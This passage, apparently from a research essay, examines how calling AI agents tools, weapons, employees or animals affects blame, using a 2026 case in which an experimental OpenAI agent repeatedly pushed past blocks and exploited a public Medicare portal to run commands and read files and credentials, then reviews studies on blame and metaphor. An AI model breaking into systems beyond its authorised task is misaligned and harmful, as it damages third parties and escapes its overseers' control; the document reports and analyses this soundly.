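# Metaphors for AI agents and their effect on judgments of responsibility

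## Four comparisons for AI agents and how people assign blame

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or changing files, rather than only returning text. Companies use agents for research, programming and office work. Some agents have done harm, and in 2026 several broke into strangers' computer systems. People who discuss these events often compare the agent to a tool, a weapon, an employee or an animal. People already have familiar answers about who is at fault when each of these does damage, and the answers differ. So it seems plausible that the choice of comparison changes whom people blame, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

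A metaphor describes one thing as another, so people apply what they know about the second to the first. If someone calls an agent a guard dog that slipped its lead, listeners assume it has an owner, even though none was mentioned. Framing is a broader term for presenting the same facts in different words, with or without a metaphor. For example, one official may call an event an "incident" while another calls it an "attack". Anthropomorphic language, which gives an AI system human traits such as thinking, wanting or deciding, is also a kind of framing, and people often use it without noticing.

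Employee framing, which describes an AI system as an employee, coworker, teammate or direct report, is harder to classify because it may be only a metaphor or may describe a real arrangement. A company can give the system a list of duties and a manager who signs off on its work. A person who then blames the manager may be reacting to that arrangement rather than to the label.

A legal analogy is an argument that the rules for one kind of thing should govern another, for example that whoever runs an agent should be liable for it as an owner is for a dog. It can succeed without changing anyone's impression of the agent. If a court accepts the argument, whoever runs the agent is liable, even if everyone in court finds the comparison silly.

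### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's account of the agent's task, the fullest available. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to use published statistics to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

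The agent had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, has it trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency before it turned to the Medicare site. There it found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server and read it back. Investigators have found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. (OpenAI's first email to the government also reported no evidence of access to credentials. Its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.)

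The rest of the story is about what people did. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 30 days to email Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese objects to the delay and the manner of the notice. He also uses anthropomorphic language to describe how the agent got past repeated blocks: "Didn't accept no for an answer, if you like." In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

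### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

"Who is responsible for this?" can mean at least four things here.

Asking who was responsible for the breach can mean asking what caused it. The agent's commands opened up the server, so the agent is one cause. Other causes are OpenAI's decision to run the model with access to live websites and the flaw in the portal that made the commands work. Calling something a cause does not mean blaming it, so a person can think the flaw helped cause the breach without blaming the staff who maintained the portal.

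Blame is the moral judgment that someone is at fault for a harm. Psychologists can measure it apart from causation, usually in vignette experiments, where people judge short written cases that differ in one detail. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants to rate causation and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. In one case, a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system obeys. On average, participants rated the system 62.2 for causing the losses but 47.4 for blame, and rated the user 82 for causation and 86.7 for blame. Blame also differs from wrongness. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, repeat an earlier point that a person in a moral dilemma might act wrongly whatever they choose, and yet deserve no blame.

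Accountability means having to answer for an outcome because of one's role. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament. He owed them an explanation because of his position, whether or not he had any part in the breach.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. The government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, which is far from clear. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie points out that an agent has no legal personality, so it cannot legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove these against a person or company, and Hattie expects that to be very difficult when the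 agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, calls OpenAI's cybersecurity "woeful" and wants Australia to prosecute. Someone could agree with Walsh that the company is to blame and still accept Hattie's view that the case would be hard to prove.

### The same breach described four ways

If we keep the facts of the Medicare case fixed and change only the comparison, we can see what each comparison implies. This is an illustration, not evidence that the comparison changes anyone's judgment.

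If people see the agent as a faulty tool, they ask what was wrong with it and who released it in that condition, which leads them to the maker. Stone comes close to this reading when he writes that a company "lost control of its own software". In this reading, the missing safeguards stand out most.

When people compare an AI agent to a weapon, they want to know who used it and whom that person meant to harm. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, an essay by the political researcher Cory Alpert, uses some of this vocabulary when it describes a hostile act and a breach of an ally's sovereign network. But Alpert argues that the comparison fails on the question of intent. Had the intruder been Russian or Chinese, Australia would have assumed that a government had chosen to attack, whereas here there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered anything. The weapon comparison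 then only supports blaming someone for leaving a dangerous tool where it could cause harm.

OpenAI's own account fits the third description, an employee who exceeded instructions, although the company does not use the word "employee". It assigned a task, and the model took "actions that we had not authorised it to take". Under this comparison, the instructions matter, and blame falls on the supervisor who should have been checking the work. It may also fall on the employee, since employees can be at fault themselves. This is the only one of the four comparisons in which the agent itself is a serious candidate for blame.

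The last comparison is to an escaped animal. Nobody expects a bull to understand trespass, so people ask whether its keeper knew it could get over the fence and how high the fence was. Alpert's opening remark about AI systems "escaping containment" fits this comparison, but a few lines later he says the model hacked "of its own volition", which would be an odd way to describe an animal's behavior.

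In this particular case the maker, the holder, the supervisor and the keeper are all OpenAI. The four comparisons therefore disagree only about what OpenAI did wrong: it built the thing badly, or left it lying about, or failed to watch it, or failed to fence it in. They would name different parties if the developer and the deployer were different. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, give the example of Microsoft, which deployed a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Imagine that a health insurer had rented the Medicare agent from OpenAI and that an analyst at the insurer had typed in the request. The tool comparison would still lead to OpenAI. The employee comparison would lead to the analyst or her manager, and the animal comparison to whichever company was running the agent and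 controlled its access to the internet. (The law has separate rules for products, employees and animals, and they need not match these intuitions.)

None of the four comparisons applies to the 30 days between discovery and notice. During that time, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and had not yet told the government, and how the agent is described is irrelevant to that delay.

### The path model of blame

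In 2014 the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a theory of how people get from noticing a harm to blaming someone for it. They call it the path model because people consider a series of questions in order, and the answer to each determines which comes next.

1. Someone notices that something bad has happened, or that somebody has broken a norm.
2. Did this party cause it? If not, they get no blame.
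3. If so, did they do it intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, what were their reasons? Smashing a car window to free a child and smashing it to steal a bag are both intentional, and the reasons account for nearly all the difference in blame.
5. If it was unintentional, did they have a duty to prevent it, and were they able to? A lifeguard who fell asleep had the duty and the ability. A lifeguard whom someone had locked in the hut had only the duty, and gets little blame or none.

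The path applies separately to each party, and Nguyen and colleagues use it that way in a study of mock jurors. They turned the steps into yes-or-no questions about the victim, the deployer and the user in each case, leaving out the step about reasons because all the harms were unintentional. They found that the answers reliably predict which of the three parties jurors will find more at fault.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was a cause of the breach but, on the available evidence, did not intend it. It is hard to deny that the company had a duty to prevent the breach, since it was running an experimental system with reduced safeguards on a network full of other people's computers. It also seems to have been able to prevent it. Walsh thinks prevention could have been as simple as "disconnecting the computer it is running on from the internet". Gibson reports that OpenAI has since added network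 restrictions and wider monitoring, which suggests that it could have done so in June. In the company's defence, it went back through its earlier runs because of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which did not happen until July. How much that excuses OpenAI depends on whether it should have needed a warning.

The agent caused the breach, but it is unclear whether it did so intentionally. Carro and Lagnado distinguish between intending an action and intending its outcome. A party intends an action if it acts knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint, and intends an outcome if it wanted or predicted the result. The agent's commands were purposeful at least in the sense that they served its search for the figures, but that does not settle whether it "knew" that it was trespassing. Stuart and Kneer, who divide a guilty mind into knowledge of the harm and desire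 for it, thought people might be willing to say that a machine calculates or predicts but reluctant to say that it knows.

If readers think the agent acted intentionally, they next consider its reasons, which were mild, since it was looking for statistics on skin medicines. Otherwise, they have to decide whether a computer program can have a duty to prevent anything. If they decide it can't, they can blame only people. So nearly every step in judging the agent depends on how much of a mind readers think it has.

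### Two dimensions of mind

Mind perception is the extent to which people see something as able to plan and act, and to feel. The standard account comes from an online survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. Respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God, judging which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain or making plans. Their answers fell along two dimensions. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency covers self-control, memory, planning, and telling right from wrong. Respondents saw the robot as having some agency but almost no experience.

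The two dimensions had different moral consequences. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more it seemed to them to deserve punishment if it had caused a death. The more experience they saw, the less willing they were to hurt it. Agency is therefore the dimension that matters for blame. (Carro and Lagnado use the same word for something else, namely how far the AI system or the human chooses the goal and the means. That is a fact about the case, and mind perception is a fact about the observer, though the first may well affect the second.)

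Together, the path model and mind perception yield a prediction for each of the four comparisons. None of the three theorists of blame made these predictions about AI agents, but they follow from the theory if a reader accepts the comparison.

| Comparison | Mind the reader sees in the AI | Predicted blame for the AI | What settles the blame for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty tool | Almost none | Very low | Whether the maker had a duty to prevent the fault, and could have |
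| Weapon | Almost none | Very low | Whether the holder meant to use it, and why; if not, whether they should and could have secured it |
| Employee | High agency, some experience | High | Whether the supervisor should and could have kept watch |
| Escaped animal | Some agency, much experience | Low | Whether the keeper should and could have kept it in |

The theory clearly predicts how the employee comparison affects blame for the AI, but not for the supervisor. An employee who knowingly ignores orders is hard to stop, so the supervisor was less able to prevent the harm and should get less blame. But calling the agent an employee may also remind people that someone had the job of watching it, in which case the supervisor should get more blame. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether there really is a supervisor with the power to step in, or only someone with the title.

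The weapon comparison also leads to two predictions. If someone aimed the weapon, it predicts that people will blame the holder heavily, based on the holder's intention and reasons. If nobody aimed it, as in the Medicare case, the prediction is close to the one for the animal, except that people have no feelings for a weapon.

If the path model is right, metaphors should matter most when people know least about the case, for instance when they have read only a headline, because a comparison can only supply answers that the reader does not already have. Someone who has read that the AI model ran without its usual safeguards, on a task that OpenAI set, can work through most of the path from those facts, so calling it a "tool" or an "employee" adds little. Studies that give participants a full and careful vignette may find small effects for that reason alone.

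### Dividing 100 points of blame

Whether a study finds that people blame humans less when they blame an AI agent more depends partly on how the researchers ask about blame. So we can't assume that talk of "rogue" agents reduces the blame people assign to companies.

Suppose a reader has 100 points to divide over the Medicare breach and at first gives 20 to the agent and 80 to OpenAI. Then she reads a description of the agent as an employee who ignored instructions. She now thinks the agent acted deliberately and raises it to 50. Her opinion of OpenAI has not changed at all, but she has only 50 points left for it. With a fixed sum, any change in the AI's share forces an equal and opposite change in the shares of everybody else:

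change for the AI = −(sum of the changes for all other parties)

Suppose she now rates each party on its own scale from 0 to 100. Under the new description, she raises the agent from 20 to 50 and leaves OpenAI at 80. The ratings can add up to 130 because more than one party can be fully to blame, as when two burglars plan and carry out a break-in together. If a researcher then converted her ratings into percentages, the agent would have 38% of the blame and OpenAI 62%, down from 80%. OpenAI would seem less to blame than before, even though she hadn't changed its rating.

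When people rate blame on separate scales, the ratings can add up to more than 100. In the first of Carro and Lagnado's studies, 50 participants read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks bank accounts on its own initiative. On average, they rated the system 78.4 for blame and the user 45, a total of 123.4. Converted to shares of 100, these ratings would be about 64 and 36, and a reader could not tell from the shares whether participants thought the user was rather blameworthy or hardly blameworthy at all.

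Blame can still shift from a company to its agent when people rate each one separately. People may think better of the company once they see its agent as a culprit, and Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing more mind in an AI system was associated with more blame for the system and less accountability for the human. With separate ratings, a drop in the company's blame is evidence that people judge it differently. If people must divide a fixed amount of blame, the drop is at least partly due to the method, because giving more to the agent leaves less for the company.

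There are still good reasons to use a fixed sum. Courts divide a single sum of damages, and Nguyen and colleagues asked their mock jurors for percentages because American juries apportion fault that way. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Participants had to reassign any points they had given the AI, and some of those points could go to the nearest human instead of the company.

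### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He held that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough to predict it and have enough control to change it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer meets this condition if the machine has a fault, and the operator meets it if the machine works as the manual describes and the operator misuses it. But a machine that learns gets its behaviour from its training and from what it encounters in use, not from instructions a programmer wrote, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. The machine is not a fit target for blame either. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, and he thought that society would have to face it or give up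 such machines, which he considered unrealistic. Stuart and Kneer add that when nobody is a proper target for blame or punishment, the people who were harmed do not feel that they have had justice.

In the path model's terms, Matthias denies the ability to prevent harm. The Medicare breach at first seems a good example, because nobody at OpenAI told the model to enter the server and, by the company's account, nobody learned of it for almost eight weeks.

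Walsh's complaint suggests the objection that one can prevent a harm without predicting the exact act that leads to it. A keeper who leaves the gate open is to blame for the trampled garden even if he had no idea which garden it would be. OpenAI could not have known that its model would find this flaw in this portal on this night, but it could have known that a model being trained to get hold of information might try to enter systems it should leave alone. It could then have cut the connection or watched it more closely. Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, remarks that "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles", which makes the risk seem even easier to foresee.

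This seems right for blame in the Medicare case. It helps less with criminal liability, where an offence may require actual intent or knowledge and Hattie's difficulty remains. It also depends on a single company having trained the model, set the task and controlled the connection. A clinic that rents an agent to book appointments online cannot disconnect it without losing the use of it, and cannot see how the developer trained it. The developer may not know what the clinic has asked the agent to do. Each could have prevented some harms but not others, so Matthias's worry applies more strongly to them than to OpenAI.

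## Does a metaphor change how people reason? Experiments on crime

The argument that metaphors for AI matter depends on evidence that metaphors matter at all, and this usually comes from a set of experiments about crime in an invented American city. For example, *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper about how metaphors affect language models, cites them for the claim that one word can have "a powerful influence" on how people try to solve social problems. Other researchers have repeated the experiments with mixed results, and the effect now looks much smaller than it did at first.

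These experiments draw on conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson set out in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They argued that people understand abstract things by thinking of them as concrete ones, so we talk of digesting information because we think of ideas as food. If they are right, changing the metaphor should change the conclusions people reach. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives the example of a struggling economy. Someone who thinks of it as bad weather should believe that nobody can control it, while someone who thinks of it as a disease should expect politicians to find a cure.

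### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal wild beast or a literal virus. They all wanted to catch the beast and then kill or cage it, while for the virus they wanted to find the source and stop the spread. So if people reason about crime through the metaphor, calling it a "beast" should make them want police and prisons, and calling it a "virus" should make them want to deal with the causes.

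In the main experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and was "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and was "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report gave crime statistics and was identical in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and reform, such as better schools or a stronger economy. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read the "beast" version and 56% from those who read the "virus" version.

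The researchers also asked the students to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 15 (3%) underlined the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works covertly. That may be so, but they asked only for the *most* influential part, so a student who knew that the word "beast" had swayed her a little could still have underlined the murder figures.

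The effect persisted when Thibodeau and Boroditsky reduced the metaphor to one word in the opening sentence, "Crime is a beast [or virus] ravaging the city of Addison". Among 253 American adults recruited online, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The effect disappeared when people instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word (64% and 65% proposed enforcement), so the word has to describe crime to have an effect.

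The effect also depended on where the metaphor appeared. When people chose one of four topics to investigate further, 40% of "beast" readers and 22% of "virus" readers picked police or prisons, but this difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next, including vague phrases such as "defense systems have weakened". If so, a comparison in a headline about an AI agent should influence readers more than the same comparison at the end of the article.

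### Adding a version without a metaphor

These experiments compared one metaphor with another, so they show a gap between "beast" and "virus", but not whether "beast" made people keener on enforcement, "virus" made them less keen, or both. The synonym experiment hints that both happened, since its figures of 64% and 65% lie between 54% and 71%, but it used a separate group of people.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version of the report that began "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that other figurative phrases in the report, such as "in good shape", might be reinforcing the metaphor, so they wrote a second set of texts without them. In two of their four experiments, people ranked five anti-crime measures before and after reading, so the researchers could see whether anyone's opinion had changed.

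One experiment, in Dutch and about the real city of Almere, had 253 participants, and three in the United States had 259, 252 and 1,026. Each person's score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two choices. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". None of the four experiments showed a reliable effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting phrases.

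Simply reading about crime did change people's answers. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, and the rise was about the same whichever version people had read. Steen and colleagues suggest that people may already understand crime well enough not to need a metaphor. They also concede that a report of a sudden crime wave may lead readers to favour enforcement however it is worded, and that three of their five measures counted as enforcement.

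### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of those three measures, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, was in the wrong category. They had counted it as enforcement themselves in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where people chose from a list of remedies and the metaphor still had an effect. Only 35 people rated the measure at that time, and they gave it 59 on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 100 (all enforcement). When 242 people rated it in 2014, they gave it 37.

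The change in scoring reverses the result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from the largest of Steen's experiments with data from a new one, for a total of 876 people. Under the old scoring, "virus" readers seemed to favor enforcement more than "beast" readers did, the opposite of the prediction. Under the new scoring, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers put an enforcement measure first.

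The metaphor changed what people chose in these data. About 32% of "virus" readers and 20% of "beast" readers picked neighbourhood watch, a difference too large to put down to chance. But no other measure differed reliably, so the support for the theory depends on what people think a neighbourhood watch is for. The 4.4-point gap in enforcement is also weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the metaphor had no effect. The gap was statistically significant only in a model that also accounted for readers' sex, age and politics.

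To get round the problem, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another 521 people to choose between two measures, police patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers. This test is cleaner but not decisive. The researchers compared the share of all answers that matched the metaphor, 54.4%, with half (p = 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time). But most people preferred patrols whichever metaphor they read, so having more people in the "beast" group would raise that share even if the metaphor had no effect. Comparing the two groups' percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

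By 2015, even the effect's defenders estimated that it was much smaller than they had reported in 2011. They had first reported gaps of about 18 points between the metaphors, twice the gap between Republicans and other voters. Their new estimate was 5 to 7 points, compared with 10 to 20 for party affiliation.

They also objected that "problem" is not a neutral word. When 248 people rated how severe each phrase made crime seem, "beast" scored 80 out of 100, "virus" 78 and "problem" only 58. A difference between "beast" and "problem" might therefore come from the strength of the language and have nothing to do with animals. "Horrific problem" scored 81, but people found it a much more ordinary phrase than either metaphor. And asking for opinions before the text, they said, might lead people to stick to their first answer or to guess what the researchers wanted. (Steen and colleagues had dropped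 the earlier questions in their last two experiments and still found no effect.)

Thibodeau and Boroditsky are right that no control is perfectly neutral and that random assignment is enough to show a difference between two metaphors. But someone deciding whether to call crime a beast wants to know what would happen if they used the ordinary word instead.

Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, people again proposed different remedies in their own words depending on whether they had read about crime as a beast or as a virus, and it made no difference whether the text used a metaphor or a simile. Open answers may be easier to influence, because people who choose from a list see remedies they would not have thought of. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* describes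 experiments in which calling loan fraud an "enemy", a "virus" or an "issue" had no effect on support for policy. In one experiment, "enemy" made fraud seem more severe than "issue" did, but only to people who had no previous experience of fraud.

### Pooling 91 experiments

Brugman and colleagues combined 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants. They required each one to have a version without a metaphor, which excluded the 2011 crime experiments but let in all four by Steen and colleagues. To compare studies with different scales, they used Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals' answers normally vary:

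d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect was 0.11. It varied with the kind of metaphor and with what the researchers measured:

| Type of metaphor | All measures | Beliefs | Attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Concepts | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

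Attitudes include which policies people prefer, and beliefs include how threatening something seems and who is to blame for it. Metaphors had no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

On this scale, the gap between "beast" and "virus" is about 0.4 in the 2011 student experiment and a little under 0.2 in the two-option test of 2015. Both gaps compare metaphors that should shift answers in opposite directions. If each metaphor accounts for half the gap, its distance from plain wording is about 0.2 in 2011 and a little under 0.1 in 2015. The 2015 figure is close to the overall average, and the 2011 figure now looks like an overestimate.

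An experiment on metaphorical words changes a few expressions, for example by writing that the euro is "under fire". An experiment on metaphorical concepts builds the whole text around a comparison, such as an election report about tactics and who is gaining votes. The results don't establish that an extended metaphor persuades people where a single word does not, because the concepts texts did not have to contain any metaphorical words. Brugman and colleagues identified them from the name of the frame, such as "strategy" or "game". Someone who reads about a candidate's tactics also gets different information from someone who reads about her policies, and that could account for much of the 0.22.

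An older meta-analysis, Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), suggests the opposite about length. It found a correlation of only 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change overall, but 0.42 when a single, unextended, novel metaphor for a familiar subject came early in the message. Metaphors for AI agents may be novel, but many readers are not familiar with the agents, so 0.42 is a poor guide to how much these metaphors change attitudes.

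Even the small averages may be too high. In Brugman and colleagues' data, experiments in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter. The difference is not quite statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if journals are more likely to publish positive results.

### What to expect for AI agents

Suppose people rate a company's blame from 0 to 100 after its AI agent has done harm, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Changing "tool" to "employee" would move the rating by less than one point if it had the average effect of metaphorical words on attitudes, or by about seven points if it had their average effect on beliefs. The second figure seems more relevant because Brugman and colleagues counted blame as a belief, but it is based on only 16 experiments, and the plausible range is about 1.5 to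 12 points. They had too few studies to estimate an effect on blame separately.

Researchers need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, and about 215 for an effect of 0.27. A study of AI metaphors with 100 people per group could easily miss an effect of either size.

Studies of AI metaphors need a version without a metaphor at least as much as the crime studies did. If people blame a company less when its agent is called an "employee" than when it is called a "tool", "employee" may have reduced the blame, or "tool" may have increased it. Adding a group that reads only "AI system" would help to separate the two explanations. A careful journalist would use that phrase in place of a metaphor. It is not perfectly neutral, but researchers can check beforehand whether it makes the harm sound less serious.

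The crime experiments also didn't measure blame. Participants said what Addison should do or look into, but the remedy people prefer is a poor guide to whom they blame. Someone may want more patrols because they work quickly, yet blame the crime on years of neglect by the city council. After the Medicare breach, a person could want every AI agent cut off from the internet without thinking anyone had behaved badly. Another could think OpenAI was seriously at fault and still oppose new rules because the existing law seems good enough.

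Metaphors could affect blame for AI more than they affected remedies for crime, because "the agent is an employee" implies an employer, whereas "crime is a beast" describes a problem without implying that anyone in particular was responsible for it. People already have views about what employers owe to those their staff harm.

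## Which metaphors people use for AI: surveys and text studies

In the crime experiments, the researchers chose the metaphors. To know whether metaphors for AI affect blame in ordinary life, we also need to know which ones people use. People often compare AI to a tool or an assistant and occasionally to an animal, but "weapon" is not a common answer. Most of this evidence is about AI in general, and much of it predates the widespread use of agents.

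### How Americans completed "AI is like ..."

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words. The researchers collected answers in 12 separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, and ended up with 11,790 usable metaphors from 12,933 people. (They threw out 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's.)

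To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model that turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then found 50 groups of similar answers and left about a fifth of the answers ungrouped. The researchers merged groups that seemed to express the same idea, which gave them 20 metaphors. For example, they combined answers about "stringing together ideas" with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and called the result "synthesizer". They added each leftover answer to the nearest group if it was similar enough, but about 1,160 answers, a tenth of the total, remained ungrouped.

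Eleven of the 20 are in this table. The other nine include "library", "genie" and "child".

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% | No reliable change |
| Brain | 10% | No reliable change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant or employee | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
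| Animal | 2% | No reliable change |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No reliable change |

The "tool" answers compare AI to things such as calculators and car engines, and the published examples describe what these can do, not who is at fault when they break. The "assistant" answers are more relevant to responsibility. One participant described AI as a personal assistant to whom you can "delegate certain tasks" but who is prone to mistakes.

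Some of the "animal" answers are about training, such as rewarding a dog for doing tricks, and others are about danger. One participant compared AI to a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", and another to a loving dog, except that "you don't know if it may suddenly bite". Neither mentioned an owner, the person the animal comparison would lead us to blame.

Some people may think of AI as a weapon even though "weapon" is not on the list. The question was how AI *works*, and "weapon" describes what people do with it. Some weapon answers may also be among the 1,160 that fitted no group, or in the "robot" group, where one example mentions the Terminator.

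### Scoring human-likeness from pronouns

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know how human-like each metaphor made AI seem. They used a language model that fills in blanked-out words, and compared the probability it gave to "he" or "she" with the probability it gave to "it":

human-likeness = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

When "AI" is blanked out of "AI is a teacher", the model completes "___ is a teacher", and "he" is much more probable than "it". If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.6 and "it" gets 0.2, the ratio is 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. A score above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a calculator" should score below zero, because hardly anyone would write "she is a calculator".

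On this score, a larger share of "animal" answers than of "assistant" answers counted as human-like, probably because people call their dogs "he" and "she". The score therefore seems to measure whether a metaphor makes AI sound like a living creature, not whether it makes AI sound able to plan and follow orders. This difference matters for blame because the path model predicts high blame for an employee and low blame for an animal.

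The researchers scored each answer's warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to words that people associate with those qualities or their opposites. All 20 metaphors scored as competent on average, and all but "thief" scored as warm.

### Changes between 2023 and 2024

The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, and average warmth rose by 41%. Average competence fell by 8%, although the AI systems were improving. These are relative changes. Warmth runs from −1 to 1 and the monthly averages were around 0.1 or below, so a 41% rise is only a few hundredths of a point.

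AI researchers also increasingly write about the technology as if it were human. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied the same pronoun score to 41,836 abstracts of research papers and found that the share with at least one sentence describing the technology in human-like terms rose from 5% to 11%. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates.

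A less formal comparison seems to show the opposite. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), a post on the blog Making Science Public, compares a list of metaphors from 2024 with one from 2025, and was produced with help from the AI model Claude. It describes a shift from hype to criticism, from "oracle" and "digital assistant" to "funhouse mirror" and "snake oil". The lists also contain the closest things to a weapon in any of these collections, "nuclear bomb" and "doomsday machine". But the 2025 list comes from academic papers, while the 2024 list covers public talk and marketing, so the difference may only mean that scholars are more critical than everyone else. The lists also don't record how often anyone used each metaphor, so they don't show whether the public as a whole has become less favourable towards AI.

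### Do metaphors predict trust?

After giving their metaphor, participants in the American survey answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Cheng and colleagues then predicted these attitudes, adding information in stages. The survey date and a person's age, gender, race and amount of AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Knowing which of the 20 metaphors the person had given added 3 percentage points, and the metaphor's scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added another 6, for a total of 21%. For willingness to use AI, the total was 18%, of which demographics, date and AI use accounted for 10 points.

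The researchers write that metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" both attitudes. That seems too strong, since more than half of what they could predict came from the other information. Still, 9 points is a lot for a single sentence to add. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

The connection between warmth and trust may be partly circular. A person who writes that AI is like "a wise old friend" who gives very helpful advice has all but said that she trusts it. The warmth score reflects the friendly words she chose because of that trust, so it partly measures what it is used to predict.

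Even if the connection is real, it could run in either direction. An illustrator might distrust AI because she thinks of it as a thief, or she might call it a thief because she has lost work to it and already distrusts it. All the participants gave their metaphor and their attitudes in the same session, so the data can't separate these explanations, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They still advise designers and business leaders to be careful with figurative language because it may affect how people behave with AI. Part of the evidence they cite is the crime experiments, where the effect has shrunk a great deal since 2011.

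People who describe AI as human-like don't always trust it more, since a human-like metaphor can be negative, such as "thief". Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did, but they trusted AI less.

The survey had no questions about blame or any particular harm, so its results don't show whether people who called AI an assistant would blame its user, or whether those who called it a tool would blame its maker.

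### The dispute over "tool" and "coworker"

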